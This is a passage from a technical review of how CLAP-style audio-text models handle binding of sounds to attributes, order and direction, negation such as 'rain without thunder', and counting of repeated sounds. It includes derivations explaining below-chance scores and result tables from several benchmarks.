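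The paper's abstract describes the models as "only marginally better than random chance". That is true of the text scores, but the audio and group scores are far below chance. The generated recordings don't seem to explain these low scores, since LAION-CLAP did slightly better on them than on the real ones, with an audio score of 8.9% against 6.5%. Even CompA-CLAP, which Ghosh and colleagues trained on deliberately wrong captions, had a group score of 15.1% on attributes, just below chance.

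*AQAScore* finds the same pattern in five versions of LAION-CLAP trained on different data. On attributes, their text scores are 31% to 37%, their audio scores 6% to 17%, and their group scores 4% to 11%. On order, their audio scores are 5% to 9% and their group scores 2% to 5%. The audio and group scores are again all below chance.

Image-text models score similarly on Winoground, where each item has two pictures and two captions with the same words. CLIP chose the right captions for 30.8% of items (the text score), the right pictures for 10.5% (the image score) and both for 8.0% (the group score). Thrush and colleagues found that every model they tested was below chance on the image and group scores.

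### Why scores fall below chance

A result below chance can be explained by the definition of the score, without assuming that the model has learned the opposite of the right answer. Ghosh and colleagues do not give this derivation.

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the embeddings of the two recordings, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the embeddings of the two captions, all scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity between a recording and a caption is then the dot product $s(a,c)=a\cdot c$. Let $d=c_1-c_2$ be the difference between the caption embeddings and $e=a_1-a_2$ the difference between the recording embeddings.

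The text score requires $a_1\cdot d>0$ and $a_2\cdot d<0$. Subtracting the second product from the first gives $(a_1-a_2)\cdot d>0$, which is the same as $d\cdot e>0$. The audio score requires $c_1\cdot e>0$ and $c_2\cdot e<0$, and subtracting again gives $d\cdot e>0$. Success in either direction, and therefore in both, is impossible unless $d\cdot e$ is above zero. Written out, this product is

$$d\cdot e=s(a_1,c_1)+s(a_2,c_2)-s(a_1,c_2)-s(a_2,c_1)$$

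or the total for the correct pairings minus the total for the incorrect ones. Geometrically, the embedding has to move in a broadly similar direction when the caption changes from the second to the first and when the recording does. If the two movements are at right angles, the model fails, even if both are large.

A positive $d\cdot e$ isn't enough, however, because a model may favour one caption or one recording regardless of the other input. Let $p=\tfrac12(a_1+a_2)\cdot d$ be the average lead of the first caption over the second across both recordings, and let $r=\tfrac12(c_1+c_2)\cdot e$ be the average lead of the first recording over the second across both captions. Then $a_1\cdot d=p+\tfrac12 d\cdot e$ and $a_2\cdot d=p-\tfrac12 d\cdot e$, so the conditions become

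$$\text{text: } \tfrac12\,d\cdot e>|p|\qquad\qquad \text{audio: } \tfrac12\,d\cdot e>|r|$$

The group score requires matching each recording to the right caption and each caption to the right recording. If $p$ is too large, the same caption scores higher for both recordings, and if $r$ is too large, the same recording scores higher for both captions. Either case counts as a failure, even though one of the two choices is right.

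An invented example shows how a model can pass one test and fail the other:

| | "A baby laughs while a woman cries" | "A woman laughs while a baby cries" |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the baby laughing | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Recording of the woman laughing | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Each recording scores 0.01 higher with its correct caption than with the other, so the item counts towards the text score. But the first recording scores about 0.1 higher than the second with either caption, so it is wrongly matched to the second caption too. Here $\tfrac12 d\cdot e$ is 0.01, $p$ is 0 and $r$ is 0.10.

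CompA's items make a large $r$ likely. The two captions share all their words, and the distances that Cheng and Lerch measured suggest that a swap moves the caption's embedding only slightly, so $d$ is short. This keeps both $d\cdot e$ and $p$ small. But $r$ doesn't shrink when the captions become more alike. The two recordings usually come from different clips, with different voices and background noise, and one of them may match both captions about laughing and crying more closely. That would explain why the audio scores are so much lower than the text scores.

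Results on Winoground show direct signs of such preferences. For pairs of pictures from the same photo series, most models had a group score of 0%, which Thrush and colleagues interpret as always choosing one picture regardless of the caption, or one caption regardless of the picture. Liu and colleagues found a related effect in audio language models that used background sounds to identify the right utterance. MiniCPM-o's answers depended more on position when the background sound was fainter and so gave weaker evidence. The right utterance came first in half the items, but the model chose the first one 41% of the time when the sound was loud and 29% when it was faint.

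The derivation also shows that 25% isn't a reliable chance level for these models. If a model can't detect binding, $d\cdot e$ should be positive about half the time. Its text score would then be 50% if its caption preferences were negligible, and near zero if they were very strong. Chance is 25% only if the four similarity scores are independent, and CLAP's are not. LAION-CLAP's text score of 34.8% on attributes therefore doesn't prove that it can bind them even slightly, and its lower score of 24.0% on order doesn't prove that order is harder for it.

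A better measure is the share of items with $d\cdot e>0$, on which guessing scores 50% whatever the preferences. Zhu and colleagues use the equivalent condition for image-text models, counting an item as correct if the right pairings have the higher total. One model they tested, SigLIP, had a below-chance group score of 10.3% on Winoground but matched 67% of the items correctly by this measure, so the group score had understated its ability.

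Ghosh and colleagues report only the text, audio and group scores, so it is unclear whether the same is true of CLAP. The text score implies that $d\cdot e$ is positive for at least 34.8% of the attribute items, but the actual share could be above or below 50%. Even a high share would have limited practical use, because the matching rule works only when two captions are known to belong to two recordings, one to each. A search tool or an evaluation metric normally scores each recording separately against one caption.

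### Timbre and lead instruments in music

Cheng and Lerch tested binding in music with two properties, an instrument's timbre and its role. They swapped the timbres of two instruments, such as a distorted guitar and a clean piano, in the captions of 140 recordings. They swapped which instrument played the melody and which accompanied it in the captions of another 123. The models again had to choose the correct caption, and every caption had two wordings.

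None of the four contrastive models was significantly better than chance on timbre. On the lead instrument, MuQ-MuLan was correct 64.2% of the time and MS-CLAP 63.0%, both significantly above 50%, but CLaMP 3 was correct only 33.7% of the time. The models' average accuracy over timbre, lead instrument and order of entry was between 43.1% and 51.9%.

The results above 50% are weak evidence of binding because each item has only one recording, so a bias toward one caption doesn't cancel out. Such a bias could explain why CLaMP 3 scored about 16 points below chance, and could equally put another model 14 points above chance. Cheng and Lerch didn't make mirrored recordings for these properties because artificially changing an instrument's timbre or role might change other things about the recording.

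They did check whether the models simply chose the more plausible phrase. Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, chose between the captions without the audio, and the contrastive models' choices agreed with its choices only weakly. Agreement was at most 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. General plausibility is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a contrastive model could still have caption preferences of its own.

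### Which sound comes from which direction

Stereo recordings allow a more controlled test, because a researcher can move a sound from left to right without changing anything else about it. In *Spatial-CLAP*, Seki, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) used this to test whether a model can tell which of two sounds comes from which direction. They took captioned clips from AudioCaps, simulated how each would reach two microphones in a room and added a direction to the caption, such as "front-left" or "right". For a mixture of two clips, the model had to score the correct caption higher than one with the directions swapped.

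The baseline reproduces an earlier method of adding direction to CLAP. It has one encoder for what the sounds are and another for where they come from, and each of its training recordings contains a single source. This is enough for one source, but with a dog on the left and a man on the right, the first encoder may capture only that there is a dog and a man, and the second only that there are sounds on the left and right. Both encoders could then give the same output if the dog and the man swapped places.

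Seki and colleagues' new model differs in three ways. They trained it on mixtures of two sources as well as on single sources. Its spatial encoder comes from a network they had first trained to detect sounds together with their directions, so its features can represent combinations of sound and direction. They also added swapped versions of the mixtures to the training data.

| Version | Direction of a single source (chance 20%) | Which source is where (chance 50%) |
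|---|---|---|
| No spatial encoder | 22.3% | 51.9% |
| Conventional training | 96.4% | 48.8% |
| New model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| New model without exchanged mixtures | 98.5% | 74.5% |
| New model with the old spatial encoder | 95.5% | 71.6% |

The conventional model recognises directions almost perfectly but can't assign them to sounds. This is one of the clearest examples in the audio literature of a model recognising a property without being able to bind it.

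The exchanged mixtures work as follows. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the two sounds, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ describe how sound travels from each of two positions to the microphones. The training data contain both

$$y=h_1*x_1+h_2*x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad y'=h_2*x_1+h_1*x_2$$

where $*$ is convolution, the operation that applies the effect of the room and position to a sound. In $y'$ the two sounds have changed places. Each batch of 128 examples includes 32 of these mixtures, their 32 exchanged versions and 64 single sources, all with their own captions.

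The captions of $y$ and $y'$, unlike most captions in a batch, mention the same two sounds and the same two directions, so a model can tell them apart only by binding each sound to its direction. Each example is therefore a hard negative for the other, a deliberately similar but wrong example that the model learns to score lower. The contrastive loss compares both recordings with both captions, the same four comparisons as in CompA's group score. To reduce this part of the loss, training has to raise the two correct scores relative to the two incorrect ones, which means increasing $d\cdot e$.

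The exchange added 7 points, from 74.5% to 81.7%, but the new training made a larger difference with the old spatial encoder, raising accuracy from 48.8% to 71.6%. Since the version without exchanged mixtures also did far better than the baseline, much of the improvement probably came from training on recordings with two sources. A model that receives only one source at a time never has to link each sound to its direction.

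The new model also generalized to mixtures of three sources, which were absent from its training data. There are six ways to assign three directions to three sounds, so guessing is right 16.7% of the time. The conventional model chose the right assignment in 16.3% of cases, the new model without exchanged mixtures in 34.3%, and the full version in 41.8%.

As with event order, a single embedding per recording can hold at least some of the information about which sound has which property, but the improvement barely shows in ordinary search. When all sounds came from one fixed position, the new model ranked the right recording first for 19.2% of captions, compared with 21.6% for the version without a spatial encoder.

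These results come from simulated rooms and only five directions. Direction is also unusually easy to manipulate, because swapping two sources takes one calculation and produces a perfect minimal pair. No equally simple operation turns a recording of a laughing baby and a crying woman into one of a crying baby and a laughing woman, so the CompA annotators had to search for such pairs by hand or generate the missing recordings.

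## Negation: captions that say a sound is absent

Someone who searches a sound library for "rain without thunder" doesn't want thunderstorms, which would also match "rain". "Thunder without rain" mentions the same two sounds but describes a different recording. A model therefore has to distinguish a caption that doesn't mention a sound from one that negates it and one that negates a different sound. The part of a sentence that "no" or "without" applies to is called the scope of the negation.

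| Caption | Rain alone | Rain and thunder | Thunder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain is falling | true | true | false |
| Rain is falling, without thunder | true | false | false |
| Thunder is rumbling, without rain | false | false | true |

Bag-of-words scoring ranks thunderstorms first for "rain without thunder", so that query gives worse results than "rain" alone. Text-to-audio generators can make the same mistake. *AudioGenX* (2025) estimates how much each word of a prompt influences the output. It reports that the generator AudioGen added thunder to the rain when the prompt contained "without thunder". The word "without" had less influence than "thunder".

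### How NegEval-Audio finds absent sounds

Captions in AudioCaps and Clotho describe what is audible, so a test of negation first needs a list of sounds missing from each recording. Kuan and Lee produced one for NegEval-Audio (July 2026). A language model extracts the sounds named in a caption, such as a dog barking and rain falling, and proposes others plausible in the same scene, such as speech, a passing car or thunder.

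A sound may be audible even if the caption leaves it out. An audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, therefore checks the recording for each proposed sound, and only the sounds it classifies as absent stay on the list. This check involves no negated sentences, so it doesn't depend on the ability under test.

To check the list, a human annotator listened to 200 recordings for 460 sounds listed as absent, and agreed that 445 of them (96.7%) were absent. An error rate of about 3% is too low to explain the main results.

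The test has two tasks. In the search task, each query consists of a recording's original caption and a true denial, for example "A dog barking while rain is falling, with no human speech". The original recording is still the right answer. The multiple-choice task is a caption choice with four options and three types of question. For a recording of rain without thunder, they would look roughly like this:

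| Question type | Right option | Example of a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | Rain is falling | Thunder is rumbling |
| Negation | There is no thunder | There is no rain |
| Hybrid | Rain is falling, with no thunder | Thunder is rumbling, with no rain |

The types follow an image test in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). Kuan and Lee's eight models are five versions of LAION-CLAP; two versions of M2D-CLAP, which differs from LAION-CLAP in architecture and training method; and WAVE-7B, which computes embeddings with a multimodal language model.

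### Adding a true denial to a search

Average recall fell on both collections when the query included a denial:

| Average over eight models | AudioCaps, original caption | AudioCaps, denial added | Clotho, original caption | Clotho, denial added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 1 | 34.1% | 26.1% | 16.1% | 14.4% |
| Recall at 5 | 69.5% | 59.8% | 38.4% | 35.8% |
| Recall at 10 | 82.8% | 75.1% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

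The effect varied between models. On AudioCaps, recall at 1 fell from 35.0% to 21.7% for one LAION-CLAP version but only from 44.0% to 39.6% for WAVE-7B. On Clotho, another LAION-CLAP version improved slightly, from 15.3% to 16.1%.

The negated phrase is true of the correct recording, so a model that processed it correctly should perform at least as well as before. If the whole phrase had no effect, including the name of the absent sound, performance would stay the same. The drop suggests that naming the absent sound makes the model rank recordings containing it higher.

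Some of the drop may occur because the new queries are longer and a language model has reworded them. Selvakumar and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone can reduce recall at 10 by up to 16%, more than the drops of 9% on AudioCaps and 7% on Clotho seen here. A control query with an equally long but harmless addition would help separate these effects from the effect of negation, but Kuan and Lee report none. Negation is also one of four abilities tested in ReasonAudio, where Zhang and colleagues found that the best of 11 systems scored only 20.7 overall.

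### Why the models score below chance

The failure is much larger on the multiple-choice questions. The table repeats the earlier AudioCaps figures and adds results for Clotho and the hybrid questions. It shows the range across the eight models, and chance is 25%.

| Question type | AudioCaps | Clotho |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 67.4% to 85.4% | 41.1% to 75.0% |
| Negation | 0.2% to 1.1% | 1.9% to 7.1% |
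| Hybrid | 14.0% to 51.3% | 19.7% to 49.9% |

A model that ignores the word "no" can do much worse than guessing. Suppose a recording of rain has a similarity of 0.5 to any caption about rain and 0.1 to any caption about thunder, whether or not the caption contains "no". "There is no rain" then scores 0.5 and "There is no thunder" scores 0.1. The model picks the false caption because it mentions the sound in the recording.

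If this explanation is right, better recognition lowers accuracy on negation questions. The results are consistent with this, since the models generally do better on affirmation questions and worse on negation questions with AudioCaps than with the other collection.

The image test provides more direct evidence. On one set of photographs, CLIP answered 82% of affirmation questions correctly but only 3% of negation questions. Alhamoud and colleagues found that when most models answered incorrectly, they often chose sentences that said a visible object was absent. Kuan and Lee don't report which wrong options their audio models chose.

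Hybrid questions are easier for a model that only checks which sounds a caption mentions, because the right option also names a sound that is present. Such a model can reject options that name only absent sounds, but it can't tell "rain, with no thunder" from "thunder, with no rain".

### A controlled test with matched recordings

In a second experiment, Kuan and Lee built recordings in which they knew every sound. They made 1,000 pairs of mixtures from ESC-50, a collection of short clips of 50 everyday sounds. Both recordings in a pair start from the same ten-second clip, such as a dog followed by rain. One adds thunder, and the other adds a sound from the same broad category, such as wind, at a similar loudness and starting at the same moment. The two recordings therefore differ only in the added sound.

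The main query has the form "dog and rain, with no thunder". The researchers compared its embedding with those of several other captions, including the affirmative version, "dog and rain, with thunder". Raw cosine similarities between captions are hard to interpret, so they used an unrelated query as the lower reference point and a paraphrase as the upper one:

$$\text{normalised similarity}=\frac{s(q,t_{\text{with}})-s(q,t_{\text{unrelated}})}{s(q,t_{\text{paraphrase}})-s(q,t_{\text{unrelated}})}$$

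Here $q$ is the embedding of the query with "no", and each $t$ is the embedding of a comparison caption. A value of 0 means that the affirmative caption is no closer to the query than an unrelated caption is, and 1 means that it is as close as the paraphrase. The average for the five LAION-CLAP versions was 1.07, so the affirmative caption, which has the opposite meaning, was on average slightly closer to the query than the paraphrase was.

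The paraphrase is a rather weak baseline, though, because it reverses the order of the dog and the rain and changes "no" to "without", while the affirmative caption only drops "no". These extra changes may account for some of the paraphrase's distance. A paraphrase that only changed "with no" to "without" would have been a fairer comparison.

Another measure, which doesn't depend on the paraphrase, is how far the embedding moves when "no" is removed from the caption. It moved only 30% as far as when a sound the caption says is present was replaced with a different one. For WAVE-7B, the figure was 12%.

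To test whether embeddings capture which sound is negated, Kuan and Lee wrote three captions for each item. All three named the same three sounds, but each denied a different one. In LAION-CLAP, these captions had an average similarity of 0.70 to one another, compared with 0.58 between a query and a version with one sound replaced. In WAVE-7B, the similarities were 0.90 and 0.70. Kuan and Lee conclude that the embeddings preserve which sounds a caption mentions better than which one it denies.

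For LAION-CLAP, changing which sound "no" applies to gives a cosine distance of 0.30, about 70% of the 0.42 for replacing a sound. But moving "no" in a caption of this form can also change the order of the sound names, so the test doesn't show how much of the distance comes from scope and how much from word order.

The most important result concerns the recordings. For each query, the researchers computed the margin

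$$m(q)=s(q,a_{\text{thunder}})-s(q,a_{\text{no thunder}})$$

which should be positive for "with thunder" and negative for "with no thunder".

| | LAION-CLAP, average of five versions | WAVE-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin for "with thunder" | +0.072 | +0.022 |
| Margin for "with no thunder" | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Correlation between the two margins | 0.76 | 0.94 |

On average, the recording with thunder scores higher for both queries. A generator trained to raise this score could therefore do so by adding a sound that its prompt rules out.

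Adding "no" does cut the thunder recording's lead in LAION-CLAP by three quarters, from 0.072 to 0.018, but this isn't enough to meet the condition for paired recording choice derived above for CompA. That condition requires half of $d\cdot e$, the margin by which correct pairings outscore incorrect ones, to exceed $r$, the thunder recording's average lead across both captions. Here $d\cdot e=0.072-0.018=0.054$, so half of it is 0.027, while $r=(0.072+0.018)/2=0.045$. For WAVE-7B, the corresponding numbers are 0.003 and 0.019. These are averages, so some individual items may still come out right.

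Kuan and Lee also wrote plain queries such as "dog and rain", but they don't report the margin for them. If that margin is close to zero, as expected from the matched recordings, the +0.018 comes from mentioning thunder.

### Could the test templates exaggerate the failure?

The near-zero accuracy on negation questions depends partly on the incorrect answer options. If the only options were "There is thunder" and "There is no thunder", a model that ignored "no" would score 50%. The same model scores close to zero when another option wrongly lists a sound in the recording as absent.

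In *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music*, Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2026) compared captions such as "A rock tune with guitar and bass" with versions that denied some or all of the same properties. Their ordinary CLAP model chose the truer caption 50% of the time, which is chance level. This result and the near-zero accuracy in NegEval-Audio are consistent with the same fault, so the difference between 50% and 1% doesn't mean that negation is harder for the models in one test than in the other.

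The music experiment also shows that a model can learn to respond to negative words without learning their scope. When Vasilakis and colleagues trained a model to separate original captions from fully negated ones, it ranked the originals higher almost every time, but it couldn't distinguish captions with half their properties denied from captions with all of them denied. Also adding true denials to the training captions raised accuracy on that comparison to only about 60%.

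"There is no thunder" is also an odd description of a recording of rain, because it is equally true of a recording of a piano, a dog or silence. A model trained to match recordings with informative captions might reasonably give it a low score. The models do much better on the hybrid questions, which are more natural because the right option also describes what is audible. Even so, the best average on either collection is only about 51%.

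Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, raise a different objection to search tests, which is that several images may fit a query but the test counts only one as correct. Sound collections probably have the same problem, which would make recall look too low. However, this can't explain why recall drops after a denial, because every recording that fits "rain without thunder" also fits "rain", so the denial can't add other valid matches.

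Their results do suggest that the fault is less visible in everyday searches than in targeted tests. A multimodal language model judged that CLIP's top image matched the requested scene for 47.2% of queries, and that it both matched the scene and lacked the excluded object for 40.3%. So when CLIP found the right kind of scene, the excluded object was absent about 85% of the time. A mention-based search can easily get this right by luck if most items in a collection lack the excluded object. That is less likely when the requested and excluded things often occur together, as rain and thunder do.

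The templates therefore exaggerate the failure in some tests, but they don't account for all of it. The positive margin on matched recordings doesn't depend on choosing between strange captions.

### False captions that name other sounds

CLAP models are better at rejecting a false caption when it describes different content. In *Audio Entailment*, Deshmukh, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could tell if a recording supports a caption, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. For a recording of someone flipping through a book, for instance, the contradicted caption describes a person typing on a keyboard. GPT-4 wrote the captions, and human annotators checked them.

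The researchers told GPT-4 not to use words such as "no", "without" and "absent", so the test mostly measures how well models detect a mismatch in content. One of the published examples does contain "no sudden loud voices". The researchers classified each caption by comparing its CLAP score with thresholds set on other recordings. Random guessing would identify a third of the contradicted captions.

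| Model | Contradicted captions identified, Clotho | Contradicted captions identified, AudioCaps |
|---|---|---|
| MS-CLAP 2022 | 37.4% | 45.1% |
| LAION-CLAP | 50.1% | 88.5% |
| MS-CLAP 2023 | 73.0% | 77.0% |

LAION-CLAP recognised only 28.7% of the true captions in the same collection, which makes the 88.5% less impressive. Its thresholds evidently placed many captions in the contradicted class. The published thresholds also assign the highest scores to contradicted captions, the reverse of how a similarity score should work. This may be a labelling error, but it calls for some caution about the accuracies.

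A classifier trained on the audio and text embeddings avoids the thresholds, and with the three CLAP models it identified 77% to 84% of the contradicted captions in Clotho. Deshmukh and colleagues show that the embeddings contain useful information about contradictions, but mostly about those a model can detect from the named sounds and scenes. A model that succeeds on a caption about typing may still fail on "no pages are turning".

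### Subtracting the denied sound

Kuan and Lee also tried to correct the embeddings without retraining the models. If $e_c$ is the embedding of the whole caption and $e_n$ is the embedding of the denied sound's name, the corrected embedding is

$$e^*=e_c-0.2\,e_n$$

For "rain without thunder", this subtracts a fifth of the embedding of "thunder". With embeddings of length 1, the dot product of a recording $a$ with the query is then $s(a,c)-0.2\,s(a,n)$, which lowers the score more for recordings that resemble thunder more. Dividing by the length of $e^*$ turns this score into a cosine similarity but doesn't change the ranking, since the length is the same for every recording.

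A small subtraction may not change which recording scores higher. In the earlier toy example, "dog barks, no car passes" scores 0.985 with the recording that contains a car and 0.696 with the one that doesn't. Subtracting 0.2 times "car passes" lowers the first score to 0.843 before rescaling, so the wrong recording still scores higher. Reversing the order would take a factor of about 0.41. In the ESC-50 test, the average margin of +0.018 would turn negative only if the name of the denied sound, used alone, scored more than 0.09 higher with the recording that contains it.

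The next table shows the gains in percentage points, averaged over the versions in each model family.

| Family | Recall at 5 with a denial, AudioCaps | Recall at 5 with a denial, Clotho | Multiple choice, AudioCaps | Multiple choice, Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | +0.1 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| M2D-CLAP | +3.4 | +3.6 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| WAVE-7B | +1.9 | +2.0 | +11.0 | +10.2 |

Kuan and Lee describe the search gains as marginal. The gains made up a smaller share of the loss where the denial had lowered scores more. Across all eight models, the correction recovered 1.7 of the 2.6 points lost on Clotho, but only 1.2 of the 9.7 points lost on AudioCaps. LAION-CLAP recovered almost none of its 10-point loss on AudioCaps.

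A stronger correction didn't help LAION-CLAP much either. Even at the best strength for each version, recall at 5 on AudioCaps rose by no more than 1.5 points. Too high a strength reduced it sharply, in one version from 61.8% at a strength of 0.2 to 36.8% at 1. The embeddings of "rain" and "thunder" probably overlap, so subtracting too much of one also removes some of the other. Part of the original loss may also have come from the longer, reworded queries, which this correction can't repair.

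WAVE-7B's large gain on multiple choice also depends on the strength. Kuan and Lee used 0.2 for every model, but this happens to be the best value they tried for WAVE-7B on both multiple-choice sets. On AudioCaps, its average over the three question types rose from 43.5% to 54.5% at 0.2 but fell to 40.1% at 0.5. Kuan and Lee report only this average for the corrected models, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from negation questions.

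The method also requires identifying which sound to subtract. NegEval-Audio supplies that information, but a search tool would have to extract it from the user's query. This is easy for "rain without thunder" but harder for "a street after the traffic has stopped", which implies an absence without a negative word. Subtracting the wrong sound would lower the ranking of the recordings the user wants.

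In *Seeing what's not there*, Aggarwal, More and colleagues had this problem with the image method that inspired the audio correction. Their rule-based parser has trouble with implicit negation and complicated phrases such as "but clearly not present, table". They also found that simply subtracting one embedding from another didn't work well in CLIP, so they instead remove the part of the caption's embedding that points towards the denied concept and then adjust the embedding's position in the space.

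Another image method, from Sammani and colleagues, shifts the text encoder's internal features in a general direction associated with negation, so it must detect a denial but need not identify the denied object. On 900 short queries, it raised the share of top results that satisfied the whole query from 44.9% to 54.3%. *SpaceVLM* (2025), also for images, represents "A but not N" as a region close to A and far from N, instead of a single point.

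## Counting: how many times a sound occurs

Changing "a dog barks twice" to "a dog barks four times" makes the caption false, but it still names the same sounds. Bag-of-words scoring should therefore miss number, as it misses order and negation. Captions can express number in several ways, some easier to test than others.

| Caption | What it counts | Can it be tested cleanly? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone knocks three times | repetitions of one sound | yes, if each has a clear start and end |
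| Three people are talking | sources | only if the number of sources is known from how the recording was made |
| Several dogs are barking | sources, without a number | no, because four, five or eight dogs all fit |

Repeated sounds make the best counting test because an editor can put an exact number of knocks in a recording. Sources are harder to count, since four barks may come from one dog or from two. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), which tests audio language models on animal sounds, scores the number of animals and the number of calls separately. Captions often use vague plurals instead of exact numbers. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), people who caption images tend to count small groups but write "several" or "group of" for larger ones.

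Even repeated sounds can be counted only if the unit is clear. *AudioX* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example annotation that lists two machine-gun sounds, meaning two bursts, not two shots. Wind and static have no natural unit, so *When Scaling Fails* (2026) instructs the language model that writes its counting questions to reject clips of mainly continuous noise.

There is less direct evidence on how CLAP handles number than on how it handles order or negation. The evidence comes mainly from a speaker-counting result and a test that includes claps, and neither uses recordings that differ only in number.

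### Counting speakers

In the original CLAP paper, Elizalde and colleagues tested the model on LibriCount, a set of recordings with 0 to 10 speakers. The model chose among eleven captions of the form "[number] persons speaking" and was right 17.9% of the time, about twice the 9% expected from guessing.

That is still compatible with almost no ability to count. Suppose a model can sort the eleven possible numbers into $k$ groups without error but has to guess within each group. If all the numbers are equally common, a group of $n$ numbers contains $n/11$ of the recordings, and the model gets $1/n$ of them right. Each group therefore adds $1/11$ to the accuracy, whatever its size, and the total is

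$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{k}{11}$$

With two groups, this is 18.2%. A model that could only tell silence from speech, or a few voices from many, would do as well as CLAP. Elizalde and colleagues don't report which numbers CLAP got right.

Supervised training on labelled recordings raised accuracy to 77.8%, close to the best earlier system's 78.5%. This training adds a small classifier to the audio encoder and replaces the captions with eleven numbered classes, so the model no longer has to connect a sound with a number word. The 60-point gap shows that CLAP's audio encoder is a good starting point for counting speakers, but that CLAP matches recordings to number captions poorly.

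It's less clear how much information about the number of speakers the encoder's features contained before supervised training. Elizalde and colleagues trained the classifier both alone and together with the encoder, and they report the better result without specifying which method produced it. The features already contained most of the information if the encoder was left unchanged, but if it was trained too, it may have learned to count speakers from the new labels.

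The model may also have trouble with speech in general, not just number words. The same model scored 10.6% on recognising spoken keywords with text prompts and 96.8% with supervised training, an even larger gap. Elizalde and colleagues suggest that CLAP does badly on speech tasks because its training captions rarely describe speech in detail. Such a model could fail on "three persons speaking" but do better on "three knocks".

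### Single, double and triple claps

For *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (August 2026), Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues collected 2,242 clips of everyday sounds in 23 classes, including single, double and triple claps. Microsoft's CLAP scored every clip against one phrase per class. The phrases for claps were "a single hand clap", "two hands clapping twice in quick succession" and "hands clapping three times in quick succession".

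CLAP chose the right broad category, such as claps or sirens, for 89.1% of the clips, but the exact class for only 54.5%. Abdoli and colleagues report its confusions among the clap classes only in a chart. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether CLAP can count claps, because most of the other classes differ in the type of sound rather than how many times it occurs.

The same grouping argument shows why. The 23 classes form 11 categories, and three of these contain two easily distinguished sounds: a cat's meow and purr, a dog's growl and howl, and a kettle's boiling and whistling. A model that separated those three pairs perfectly but guessed within every other category could distinguish 14 groups. If it also chose the right category 89.1% of the time, its accuracy would be about

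$$0.891\times\frac{14}{23}\approx 54\%$$

CLAP could therefore have reached its overall score by guessing the number of claps, and that score alone doesn't show whether it did.

A good result on the clap classes would also be hard to interpret. The phrases differ in more than number, since only two contain "in quick succession" and one mentions "two hands" as well as "twice". The recordings are not matched either, so a model might identify a triple clap because the clip contains more sound.

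### Number words in image-text models

Researchers have tested number words more directly with images. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss et al., 2023) introduced CountBench, a set of 540 images that each show two to ten objects of one kind. Given nine versions of each caption that differed only in the number, CLIP chose the right one 31.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. *CountCLIP* (2024), a replication, reports 27.5% for a CLIP model of the same size.

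By the grouping argument, a model that could sort the nine numbers into just under three groups would score 31.7%. The searches that Paiss and colleagues show are consistent with this. When a query specified more than three objects, CLIP often returned images with arbitrary numbers of them, and often returned the same images for different numbers.

Further training with captions that gave a wrong number raised CLIP's accuracy to 75.9%, so CLIP's basic design, which CLAP shares, doesn't prevent it from matching numbers up to ten. But an image shows all its objects at once, while an audio model must separate events over time. The result makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that CLAP could learn to count repetitions.

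A wrong count can also have several causes. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes failures to recognise the objects, to represent their number and to express that number in words. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a linear classifier could read the number of objects from early layers of the image encoders they tested. Differences in accuracy between their models came mainly from the language model that produced the answer. The vision-language models they tested generate text and don't compare embeddings, but the pattern resembles one possible explanation of the LibriCount result, that the encoder represents number but the link to words is weak.

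### Counts in generated audio

Text-to-audio generators also have trouble with numbers. Tian and colleagues created T2A-bench, a set of 2,000 prompts, 500 of which test counting. Each counting prompt specifies one type of sound and how many times it should occur, from one to five, with 100 prompts for each number. One is "A single, loud bark from a dog in the distance."

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, scores each generated clip. It first lists the sounds in the clip and how often each occurs, without access to the prompt, so that the requested number doesn't influence the count. It then compares this list with the prompt. Only an exact match is correct, so three barks instead of four fail just as silence does.

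The table combines results from *AudioX-Turbo* (Tian and colleagues, 2026) and *Audio-Oscar* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It also gives each generator's average CLAP score on AudioCaps prompts, where available. The column for requested sounds covers all 2,000 prompts, some of which ask for several sounds.

| Generator | CLAP score on AudioCaps | All requested sounds present | Exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
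| AudioLDM | 0.20 | 18.6% | 4.0% |
| Make-An-Audio 2 | – | 32.4% | 4.0% |
| Tango 2 | 0.36 | 25.2% | 4.6% |
| MMAudio | 0.30 | 26.6% | 4.8% |
| AudioGen | 0.27 | 24.4% | 5.4% |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.22 | 20.1% | 7.4% |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.21 | 31.2% | 9.8% |
| AudioX | 0.30 | 34.2% | 12.4% |
| AudioX-Turbo | 0.29 | 74.8% | 21.8% |
| Audio-Oscar | – | – | 22.6% |
| AudioX-Base | 0.27 | 75.0% | 24.0% |

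The best generators do about as well as one that ignores the requested number. A fifth of the prompts ask for one occurrence, so a generator that always produced the right sound exactly once would score 20%. With 500 prompts, the margin of error for the top three generators is nearly 4 points either way, so AudioX-Base is barely above 20% and the other two are not clearly above it.

Generators with higher CLAP scores don't count better, so the score is little help in choosing one that counts well. Tango 2 has the highest CLAP score in the table but one of the lowest count accuracies, while AudioX-Base has the best count accuracy with a middling CLAP score. The comparison is loose because the two measures use different prompts.

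More informative training captions seem to improve counting. Tian and colleagues' model produced the right count for 2.8% of the prompts when trained on class labels alone, and for 10.2% when trained on detailed captions, some of which gave the number of each sound. The model trained on detailed captions also produced the requested sounds more often, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

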